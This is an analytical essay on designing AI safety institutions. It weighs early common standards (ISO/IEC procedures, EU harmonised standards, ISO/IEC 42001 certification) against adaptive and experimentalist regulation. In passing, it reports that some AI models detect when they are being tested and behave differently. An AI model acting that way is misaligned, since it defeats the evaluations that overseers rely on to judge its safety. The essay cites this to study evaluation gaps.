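# Exploration versus standardization in the design of institutions for AI safety

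## What the two designs are, and why AI safety makes the choice hard

AI safety institutions include regulators, standards committees, publicly funded testing laboratories and the safety teams inside AI companies. Whoever designs one must decide how many ways of working to allow at once. Suppose two countries share the same worry about dangerous AI models. One parliament tells its regulator to write a single safety test that every developer must run before releasing a model. The other tells its regulator to let several tests run side by side, compare the results, and drop or change the tests that do badly.

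A single test lets buyers, courts and rival developers compare one model with another, and developers know in advance what they have to pass. But if the test measures the wrong thing, every model can pass it with the same flaw. Running several tests makes this less likely but costs more, and while the regulator is still comparing the tests, some developers will release models based on results from the worse ones.

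The single test is an example of standardization, which means agreeing on one documented way of doing or measuring something and getting many parties to use it. The competing tests are an example of exploration, which means trying different approaches to learn which works, while accepting somewhat worse performance now. The two designs depend on each other, because a regulator cannot rank five tests without a common measure, and a standard written before anyone has tried the alternatives is mostly a guess.

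If everyone knew which methods worked best, standardizing on them would be the easy choice, because trying alternatives would be wasteful. How far AI safety is from that point depends on what kind of knowledge is missing.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual starting point is the distinction in economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between "risk", where people can measure the chances, and "uncertainty", where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it can estimate from its records roughly how many houses in ten thousand will burn, though not which ones. A manufacturer deciding whether the public will want an entirely new product faces uncertainty because there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight added that people facing a one-off decision still express their hunches as odds. An expert's "ten per cent" may therefore rest on a long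 record or only on judgement, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

Later researchers on decision-making added a worse condition, deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these disagreements is enough, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. A coastal city planning its sea wall for 2100 may face all three: scientists disagree about how fast the ice will melt, there are no agreed odds for future emissions, and residents disagree about whether to save the houses or the beach.

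Much policy advice starts from a forecast and works out the best response to it. Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that under deep uncertainty, such advice can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. One alternative is to test each candidate policy against many possible futures and prefer one that performs tolerably in most of them. Planners use this method for climate and disaster risk, but it remains largely untested for advanced AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

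AI fits the description of deep uncertainty fairly well. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, attached no probabilities to its scenarios for AI up to 2030. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues from Knight's distinction that rules based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable and that governments should put more effort into redress, perhaps through insurance. But insurance is a little awkward as a remedy for unforeseeable harms, since it works best where there are many similar cases to pool. Knight did allow that pooling helps somewhat even with true uncertainties, but it would help least with an unprecedented disaster.

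### Exploration and exploitation

The idea that an organisation has to budget for exploration comes largely from the organisation theorist James March. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) contrasted exploration (search, experiment and risk-taking) with exploitation (refining and efficiently using what an organisation already knows how to do). Both draw on the same money and staff. An organisation that only explores collects half-developed ideas and becomes good at none of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

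March claimed that organisations tend to drift towards exploitation because the returns from refining a familiar method come sooner, are surer, and go to the people doing the refining. The benefits of exploration come late, if at all, and often go to somebody else. An organisation also gets better at a method the more it practises it, which gives it a reason to practise it more. For example, a laboratory that has run the same set of safety tests for three years can run them cheaply and quickly, and can easily compare the results with last year's. A new test will look worse on all these counts in its first year, even if it would be the better test by its third.

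March used a small simulation to show how agreement can come too early. Reality in the simulation is a list of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about those facts, and the organisation has an official set of beliefs as well, which March calls the code. In each round, two things happen:

- Where a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's view with probability *p₁*.
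- The code moves towards the majority view of those members who currently have more facts right than it does, at a speed governed by *p₂*.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. The members and the code, which is the organisation's official view, eventually agree, though some of their shared beliefs may be false. Averaging over 80 runs, March found that organisations ended up with the most accurate beliefs when members adopted the code slowly (low *p₁*) and the code was quickly updated with the beliefs of better-informed members (high *p₂*). The code can improve only by taking in beliefs that differ from it, and fast conformity removes those differences before they can be used.

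A mixture of fast and slow conformers also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Most of the improvement came from the slow members but went to the fast ones, so nobody had a self-interested reason to be slow. A country that keeps testing AI models in its own way while its neighbours adopt a common method would be in a similar position, because it would bear the burden of trying something different and the others could copy whatever worked.

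March's most relevant result for a fast-changing technology came from giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every round. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody was left to notice that the facts had changed. Replacing about a tenth of the members with newcomers each round prevented this collapse, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced.

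These results come from a toy model and show that the mechanism is possible, not how strong it is in any real agency. The simulation also generously assumes that the code takes beliefs only from members who are better informed, so something in the model already sorts good beliefs from bad. A regulator comparing AI safety tests has to do that sorting itself, and it may not be able to.

March's paper favours variety only in some situations. When many rivals compete and only the best result counts, several independent projects can beat one coordinated effort even if their average result is worse, because one of them may turn out exceptionally well. When the aim is to avoid finishing last, variability does harm. The search for a better safety test looks like the first situation, while protecting the public from the most careless developer looks more like the second. By March's reasoning, a government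 might sensibly encourage many tests and still require a common minimum of protection.

### Unsettled goals and unsettled mechanisms

The goals and mechanisms of AI safety are both unsettled, and the two problems call for different remedies. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who should decide, and nobody knows well enough which tests and safeguards work. In the terms of deep uncertainty, the disagreement over goals is about how to value outcomes, while the disagreement over mechanisms is about how the system works and how likely the outcomes are.

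Safety goals are less settled in AI than in older industries. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers have not agreed on comparable limits. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (say, at helping with a cyberattack) that trigger extra precautions. Each company sets its own thresholds in a safety framework, a published account of which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear.

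Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline. Some use human performance as the baseline, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that moving baselines can hide a steady rise in danger. If each of ten successive models poses 5 per cent more risk than the one before, each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

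It is just as unsettled who should decide what risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, a public body, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI has no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A summit of governments in Seoul made shared thresholds a goal in 2024, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no single authoritative set had appeared. Companies have their own thresholds, and a public campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, now calls for limits that would bind everyone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats the company thresholds and the campaign as parts of the same unfinished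 effort.

Safety tests can miss the problems they are meant to catch. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same as the unadjusted models on standard benchmarks, so a regulator relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, which makes a good score harder to interpret.

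Evidence can in principle settle an argument about mechanisms. Researchers can run two safety tests on the same models, watch what the models do after release, and keep the test that predicted it better. This kind of trial can't settle an argument about goals, because two people can accept the same estimate of danger and still disagree about whether the benefits justify it. That disagreement has to be resolved through politics, or at least through some procedure that the losers will accept. A technical committee that sets the pass mark for a safety test is therefore also deciding how much danger other people will bear, whether or not its members see their job that way.

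The two problems are hard to separate in practice. Capability thresholds became popular partly because they serve as a proxy for a risk that developers find hard to estimate directly. As long as nobody can say how likely a given ability is to cause a given harm, a parliament that set an aviation-style limit for AI could not reliably tell whether a model met it.

### Institutions that lean one way or the other

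Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring companies, researchers and officials together to agree on documents that others then adopt. They lean towards a common method, and they can set standards too early. They wrote their existing AI risk standards mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task, before today's general-purpose models arrived.

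Adaptive management comes from ecology and natural resource management. It means running a policy as a test, with predictions, monitoring and planned revision. For example, a fisheries agency might predict the effects of different catch limits, write those predictions down, try the limits in similar waters, and then adjust them based on the fish counts.

Experimentalist governance applies a similar approach to law and public administration. It sets provisional common goals, lets local bodies choose how to pursue them, compares the results and regularly revises the goals. Because the goals are open to revision as well as the methods, it is more political than a fisheries trial usually is.

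Real institutions mix these designs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, calls for developers to estimate the risks of their models but lets them express the estimate as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other suitable form.

### Three positions and where they part

All of these institutions have to act on incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work by acting early, or leave the public exposed by waiting.

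Some people want common standards early because, they argue, little can be learned from the present variety of approaches when outsiders cannot compare the results. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers' thresholds would be easier to understand if companies applied them as consistently as the aviation industry applies its own. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence, though this could still leave the final rules open.

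Others want organised experimentation. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies respond to any fixed set of risk categories by redesigning products and paperwork to fit it, so compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz therefore wants governments to treat each policy as a hypothesis and revise it as they see how companies react. Xavier proposes a more administrative version, with reviews every three or six months and controls that tighten automatically when warning signs appear. Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that an AI regulator run this way does better.

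A third group would build public capacity before fixing rules, by hiring people who can evaluate models, setting up incident reporting, and gaining access to the information that companies hold. The World Internet Conference report gives this position some support. It assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government without such records will struggle to tell whether a standard or an experiment is working.

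The three camps disagree on a few questions, most of them factual. They disagree about whether a poor standard can be corrected once adopted, or whether lock-in makes it too expensive to replace. They also disagree about whether governments and companies that try different approaches study one another's results, how much harm might occur during a trial, and whether anyone could undo it. Bengio and colleagues observe that weak coordination between countries lets companies move to wherever the rules are laxest, while strong coordination leaves less room for regulatory experiments.

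The disagreement over goals is harder to turn into a factual question. An early standard gives much of the decision to whoever sits on the standards committee. An experimental regime keeps the decision open, which may suit people who expect to get their way later and alarm those living with the risk in the meantime. Advocates of building capacity first reply that a public authority has little say under either arrangement if it can't check the companies' figures, but they still need to explain which rules should apply while it learns.

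## The case for setting common standards early

A standards committee's power depends on who votes and what stages a draft must pass. Two of the largest international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. Companies, universities and other groups supply the experts who write the drafts, but the national bodies vote on them.

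### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), which took effect in October, an international standard normally goes through six steps:

1. A national body or another committee proposes the project. The committee's participating members, meaning the countries that have signed up to take an active part, usually have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of their votes, and at least four or five of them (depending on the size of the committee) must promise experts.
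2. A working group of those experts writes a draft and revises it until the group agrees.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, usually for eight weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus.
4. All the national bodies can vote in a 12-week enquiry. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
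5. If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, the text normally goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds.
6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard with a "stability date", at most five years away for a first edition. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

ISO will replace its regular reviews of standards with stability dates in May 2027, according to ISO (2026). A committee can still revise a standard sooner, or confirm it for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes.

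Consensus in this system means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether opposition meets that description. Opponents have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto.

The voting rules also favour technical objections. A country that votes against a draft in the enquiry must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. This suits objections about how to test a model, but a country that thinks the committee is accepting too much danger has to express that in technical terms.

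### How a European standard gains legal weight

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, follow similar steps, but their standards can carry a legal benefit. For the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the process starts when the European Commission sends them a request. The request lists the parts of the law to cover and sets a delivery date (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). CEN and CENELEC may refuse it but seldom do.

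Once a project begins, member countries must pause their own work on the subject, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*. Experts then write the draft, building on ISO and IEC texts where they can. National bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry and cast weighted votes. These bodies are supposed to balance the views of industry, public authorities and civil society at home, but those groups have no vote of their own, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*.

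A draft that needs technical changes goes to a second, formal vote. From early 2027, a draft that passes the enquiry without such changes will normally go straight to publication, under reforms in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. Every member country must then adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. CEN and CENELEC review it within five years.

These rules leave little room for exploration. National bodies stop developing alternatives while the common text is still a draft, and drop conflicting standards when it is published. In March's simulation, the organisation learned from members who were slow to conform. The procedure largely removes such members, at least among national standards bodies.

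In the last step, the Commission checks the published text against its request and the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that courts and inspectors assume the product meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then work out for itself how to comply and defend its reading of the law.

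EN 18286, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, was the first AI standard to take effect as a harmonised standard. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dates from October 2025. The formal vote closed in June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the harmonised standard took effect.

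The other standards in the request are late. The Commission has also not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Developers of these models, which cause most of the worry about AI safety, can follow a code of practice, but for now doing so gives them no presumption of conformity.

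Outsiders can't easily follow the drafting. Pouget and colleagues report that confidentiality rules stop the experts from revealing working drafts. They also report that CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, which makes it easier for large companies to take part than for charities or academics. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in the work on AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

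### What each type of standard fixes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that people who call for AI standards often don't make clear which type they want. The type matters a good deal, because a standard can settle anything from almost nothing to almost everything.

| Type | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
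| Vocabulary | What words mean | What anyone should do | A shared definition of an AI "incident" |
| Measurement | How to produce a result | Which result is good enough | A common way to test the accuracy of face recognition |
| Management process | Which steps an organisation takes and which records it keeps | How safe the product turns out to be | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Performance | The result a product must reach | How to reach it | A maximum lead content for a food |
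| Design | The solution itself | Very little | The dimensions of a shipping container |

A performance standard settles a disagreement about goals. For example, a limit on lead in food sets how much risk the public will accept and lets each producer decide how to stay below the limit. A design standard settles the method by requiring everyone to build the same way, so it does the most damage if the committee picks the wrong solution.

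Performance standards work best where experts have long experience with a product. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the AI Act's standards will contain numerical limits like those for food, because AI systems are too varied and too new. They instead expect standards that describe a process and require expert judgement to apply properly.

Vocabulary and measurement standards constrain institutions less than other standards do, but they aren't neutral. If a committee defines an "incident" as an event that has hurt someone, companies that follow the definition may never report near misses. A common test also gives developers a reason to improve whatever it measures.

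### Cihon's argument and its successors

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the first full case for using standards to govern AI development. Cihon starts from the fear that countries will compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. No country can solve this problem alone, and a new international agency would take time to build. But standards bodies already exist and have experience getting rules adopted around the world. One of their cybersecurity standards had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries by 2017.

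Cihon distinguishes standards that people want to follow from those that need enforcement. A phone is more useful if it can call other makes of phone, so manufacturers have good reason to use a common protocol. Pollution is different because the polluter saves money while other people bear the harm. This is an externality, and a careless AI developer may create one too.

In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn 5 if both run an expensive safety test, and 3 if neither does, because customers then trust neither product. If only one runs the test, the careful developer earns 1 and the careless one earns 6. Each does better by skipping the test whatever the other does (6 beats 5, and 3 beats 1), even though both would earn more if both ran it than if neither did. A penalty of more than 2 for skipping makes testing the better choice in either case. But an inspector can't penalise anyone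 for skipping a test that nobody has defined, so a common standard would help by defining it.

It is less clear how often such races happen. Cihon concedes in a footnote that researchers seldom observe countries racing to weaken their rules, since policies and corporate investments change slowly. Cihon expects AI to be different because the stakes are higher. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and much of the case for acting early depends on it.

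Common standards also give buyers requirements they can enforce. A manager at the US Department of Defense can name a standard when inviting bids for software, write it into the contract and then judge the contractor against it. Cihon adds that following a standard can protect a firm in a lawsuit and lower its insurance premiums. This helps an injured customer if the standard is good, but a weak standard may help the firm more than the customer.

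Common standards also build trust between rivals. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about how it works without publishing research that others could misuse. Agreement on definitions and measurements can make stronger commitments easier to reach later. Cihon's precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a loose framework that led to the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

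Several forces help standards spread between countries. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Large companies may demand that their suppliers follow a standard, or lobby foreign governments to impose rules that the companies already have to obey at home. The chemical company DuPont, for example, pushed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

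The trade rules look weaker on closer inspection. In 2015, governments sent the World Trade Organization about 25,000 notices of new measures, and members raised 473 concerns but brought only 6 disputes. The rules also let a country depart from an international standard for urgent reasons of safety or national security, the reasons a government would most likely give for writing its own AI rules. They do not cover fundamental research, and Cihon accepts that a safety standard for basic AI research would be unprecedented and would probably not appear without a deliberate effort by researchers.

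In a shorter article the same year, Cihon argued that standards were a sensible first step because AI was at an early stage and its governance at an even earlier one. Later advocates put more weight on fragmentation. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) want widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity" because one country's rules cannot contain a technology that crosses borders. They report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The increase shows growing trouble, though some of it probably reflects wider use of AI and closer press attention.

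Governments have made a similar case. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, British official Paul Gaskell called for standards bodies to coordinate so that they don't duplicate one another's work or split the field. Qiao and colleagues call for comparable safety evaluations, which is easier to defend than calling for common rules, because countries can agree on how to run a test and still disagree about the pass mark.

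### The Brussels effect

Rules can also spread without an international agreement. Legal scholar Anu Bradford has described the "Brussels effect", in which the EU sets a demanding rule for its own market and the rest of the world ends up following it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two versions. In the de facto version, companies apply the EU rule everywhere because running two systems would cost more. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rule into their own laws.

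The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the best-known digital example. Apple, Google and other large companies adopted its standards worldwide, and lawmakers in California and Brazil drew on it for their privacy laws.

Bradford argues that EU rules spread beyond Europe only under certain conditions. The EU needs a large market, the expertise to regulate it and a willingness to set strict rules. Companies must also find it hard to move their business away from European customers, and difficult or expensive to make a separate version of their products for Europe.

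AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Training a separate large model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule on training could well spread, but a rule on chatbot answers might not, because a developer can add a filter for European customers or withhold a feature from them. In 2023 Bradford thought AI might be the next example of the effect. Crum doubts it and expects regulators to borrow from one another instead.

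Even if Bradford is right, the Brussels effect would make the quality of the first rule matter more, because companies worldwide would copy its mistakes. Almada and Radu, whom Crum discusses, argue that the AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law, and that its global success would spread an approach unsuited to that purpose.

### Can committees agree on the easy standards first?

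The main objection to early standards is that a committee can write down only what its members know at the time, and lock-in may keep a poor standard in use once companies have trained staff and bought tools to match it.

Advocates can reply that this applies mostly to design and performance standards. Two laboratories can agree on what "incident" means without knowing which safeguard prevents incidents. They can also agree to assess risks before release, name the person responsible and keep records, while each still uses its own safety tests. The common vocabulary and records would make those tests easier to compare.

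ISO and IEC have a procedure that suits this approach. When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which is less settled than a full standard. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard. A committee could publish two ways of testing a model for dangerous abilities and wait to see which works better. It could not do this if a full standard had already settled the matter.

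The reply is convincing for vocabulary, as long as the committee chooses its definitions carefully. Process standards are harder to defend, because a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. The organisation decides which activities its management system will cover, writes an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, then chooses controls to deal with those risks. It compares these controls with a list in the standard and explains why it leaves any out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong.

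An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body. The body's auditor reads the organisation's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The auditor might pick one AI system, ask for its risk assessment, check that the right manager approved it and follow up on a problem it identified. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

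The certificate is therefore evidence that the organisation has a working management system for the activities it chose to include. It does not report a model's safety test scores or show that the tests were good. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that gives any real help with a cyberattack, while another would release one that gives a lot of help. Both can earn the certificate if they assess the risk, record their decisions and follow their own rules.

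A process audit can also miss a fault that the company's own tests don't detect. For example, standard benchmarks did not detect the extra errors in the models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer. A company could run those benchmarks before and after the adjustment, file the results, approve the release and pass the audit.

EN 18286 raises a similar problem with more at stake legally. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system. It gives a presumption of conformity only with the matching requirements of the AI Act, so a company can't use it to prove that a model is accurate or secure. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German guide for companies, discusses ISO/IEC 42001 alongside EN 18286, but a 42001 certificate brings no presumption of conformity.

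Environmental management has a longer record. ISO 14001 asks companies to manage their effects on the environment in much the same way. Cihon reports that it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. The standard spread better practices to middling firms that did not compete on their environmental record. Cihon also says it has not solved the larger environmental problems. The certification figures don't measure how much less the certified sites polluted.

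Process standards may still be worth having early for the records they produce. If many developers logged their tests, incidents and near misses in the same form, a regulator could compare what each developer predicted with what happened after release. It could then drop the tests that predicted badly and eventually write a performance standard based on some evidence. A 42001 audit doesn't allow this comparison, because the auditor samples the records privately and the public sees only the certificate. A government that wants to learn from early standards would also have to require reports in a common format and employ people who can read them.

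## The case for governing by organised experiment

A regulator with good records of what developers predicted and what later happened could also choose some of its rules partly for what it would learn from them. Ecologists worked out how to do this for fisheries in the 1970s and 1980s. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam later described a more political version, in which the parties revise their goals as well as their methods.

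### Adaptive management

The ecologist C. S. Holling led the group that developed adaptive management at IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978) applied it to practical problems such as fisheries and pest control. IIASA's *Adaptive Environmental Management* describes a procedure in which managers, experts and analysts put what they know into one or more computer models. Building the models shows them which missing facts they need most. They test alternatives on the models, and the managers return to their organisations with a set of plans. Monitoring then begins, and the managers adjust the plans when something unexpected happens.

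Writing down a prediction makes a mistake easier to see. If a fisheries agency predicts a catch of 50,000 tonnes and gets 30,000, it knows that something in its model is wrong, whereas without a prediction it could explain away almost any catch.

Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, asked what to do when several models fit the facts. Agencies had let some stocks run down and managed others so cautiously that they missed large harvests. They could not predict from ecological theory how many young a given stock would produce, so they had to learn it by managing the stock.

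One of Walters's examples is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in Canada. The records for 1939 to 1973 show how many fish the agency allowed to spawn and how many offspring reached the fishery four years later. Two quite different curves fit those records, and only one predicts higher yields if the agency lets more fish spawn. More years of the same policy would hardly help show which curve is right, because the two differ only at numbers of spawning fish that the agency had not tried.

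Walters therefore gives the manager three tasks. The first is to build rival models that all fit past experience but disagree about what would happen outside it. The second is to look for a policy that takes account of how today's decision will affect what later managers know. The third is to improve monitoring, to notice sooner how the stock responds, and to help the industry become flexible enough to react quickly to unexpected changes.

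### Passive and active learning

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish trial and error from two more deliberate ways of learning. A passive manager builds the single model that best fits the data and acts as if it were correct. An active manager considers several models and may choose an action because it will help show which is right.

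A hypothetical salmon river shows the difference. Either the river is already full, so extra spawning fish add nothing, or it has room for more. The catch is the number of fish that return minus the number left to spawn.

| Fish left to spawn | Return if the river is full | Catch | Return if the river has room | Catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 4 million | 3 million | 4 million | 3 million |
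| 2 million | 4 million | 2 million | 7 million | 5 million |

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the river is full. A passive manager leaves 1 million fish to spawn each time and sees 4 million return. Both theories predict this result, so the manager's estimate stays at 75 per cent for ever, even if it is wrong. Permanently leaving 2 million to spawn looks worse, because the average catch would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.75 million, compared with 3 million now.

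Leaving 2 million fish to spawn would be a poor permanent policy, but an active manager can benefit from trying it once. The trial reduces the catch by 1 million fish. If only 4 million return, the manager goes back to the old policy. If 7 million return, the fishery gains 2 million fish in every later run. The larger return has a probability of 0.25, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 million fish per run, which on average makes up for the lost catch after two more runs.

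Smaller trials can give up more fish in total than one bold trial. Suppose natural variation moves the return up or down by about 1 million fish (one standard deviation). If the river has room, leaving an extra 100,000 fish to spawn would raise the return by about 300,000, and the manager would need some 45 runs to distinguish that increase from natural variation (at two standard errors). If the river turned out to be full, those 45 trials would have given up 4.5 million fish, against 1 million for the bold one.

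Walters reached a similar conclusion from formal optimisation. Managers learned almost nothing about the large uncertainties from small changes, which still annoyed the fishing industry. The best policy was usually to make either no deliberate change or a big one. Walters pictured the choice as a doughnut. In the hole, managers keep everything steady, and their uncertainty grows as the environment slowly changes. In the ring, they change enough to learn. Beyond the outer edge, they take indefensible risks.

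If every AI developer spends four weeks testing a model before release, a regulator can't tell whether the fourth week catches anything. Letting some developers stop a day early wouldn't tell it much. It would have to compare very different amounts or kinds of testing, and for the most capable models it might not know how much variation is safe.

By this standard, much of what people call adaptive regulation is passive. Rist, Campbell and Frost, in *Adaptive management where are we now*, found that many writers use "adaptive management" for any management that draws on past experience. The quarterly reviews that Xavier proposes for AI would help a regulator notice trouble, but the regulator would struggle to learn which of its controls worked unless it also varied something on purpose.

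Adaptive management also needs some agreement about what to aim for. Every experiment in a fishery trades today's catch against later catches, and Walters concedes that fishing crews and conservationists seldom agree on how to balance the two. If people care little about later catches, they have no reason to experiment.

### The four elements of experimentalist governance

Sabel and Zeitlin's theory is about situations in which the goals are unsettled too. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define experimentalist governance by four elements:

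1. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups that have a stake, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress.
2. The local bodies get broad freedom to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return, they report regularly on their results and take part in a peer review, which compares those results with the results of others who used different means.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the reviews.

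A "local body" can be a national ministry, a regulator or a company. *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) describes the elements as functions that many different institutions could perform. For example, countries might compare their results through a formal review, a standing forum of regulators or an EU agency.

The goals are deliberately broad. One EU law on equal treatment requires employers to make "reasonable accommodation" for disabled workers, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the various countries provide. Another sets the goal of "good water status" and leaves governments to define it. Regulators could develop the meaning of "acceptable risk" in AI the same way, by comparing what each of them had accepted and why. But the comparison could also hide a slow rise in risk, as developers' moving baselines can. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge a related worry that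 open-ended definitions could leave rights vulnerable to shifting social preferences.

The EU's law on environmental impact assessment is one of their main examples of revision. Since 1985 it has required governments to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, while leaving them considerable freedom in how they do so. Governments share information on how this works in practice, and the Commission reports on it every five years. When those reports showed that developers were neglecting alternatives to their projects, the EU made them describe the main alternatives they had studied and explain their choice. Later amendments gave the public earlier chances to comment and required authorities to respond. In 2001 the EU extended assessment beyond single projects to broad plans.

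The environmental benefit is less clear. Sabel and Zeitlin quote the researcher Andrea Lenschow, who ranks this law among the worst implemented in EU environmental policy, but they side with Joanne Scott and Jane Holder, who found some signs that assessments had dissuaded authorities from certain projects. The example is good evidence that a law can include a working procedure for its own revision, but weaker evidence that the revised law achieves its purpose.

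### When the design fits

Sabel and Zeitlin think experimentalist governance is possible under two conditions. The first is strategic uncertainty, where policymakers recognise that they don't know how to reach their declared goals. The second is that no one has enough power to impose a solution without considering the others' views. Parties who neither have a ready answer nor can force one through have a reason to treat a negotiation as a shared problem.

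AI safety meets the first condition fairly well. Whether it meets the second depends on who makes the rules. A national parliament can impose a rule on a developer at home, while countries negotiating with one another usually can't. Sabel and Zeitlin also warn that a scheme may never start when power is spread out. There may be too many participants to agree on even a broad goal, or one powerful participant may be able to veto everyone else's proposals. A country that is home to several leading AI developers could block a scheme by refusing to take part.

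The second condition may be less strict than the theory suggests. In a thesis on EU energy regulation, Rangoni argues that when the Commission was more uncertain, it let governments and companies try different approaches and compared them, even where power was less widely spread. If that holds more generally, a strong national regulator might choose to experiment simply because it is uncertain.

### Accountability without a fixed rule

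Normally a legislature gives an agency instructions and later checks whether it followed them. This works only if somebody knows the goal precisely enough to write the instructions. Sabel and Zeitlin draw on research by Phedon Nicolaides and colleagues into how countries carry out EU policy. A national agency may bend an instruction for its own convenience and in doing so discover an option that its writers would have preferred. Under a simple check against the instruction, the discovery would count as disobedience.

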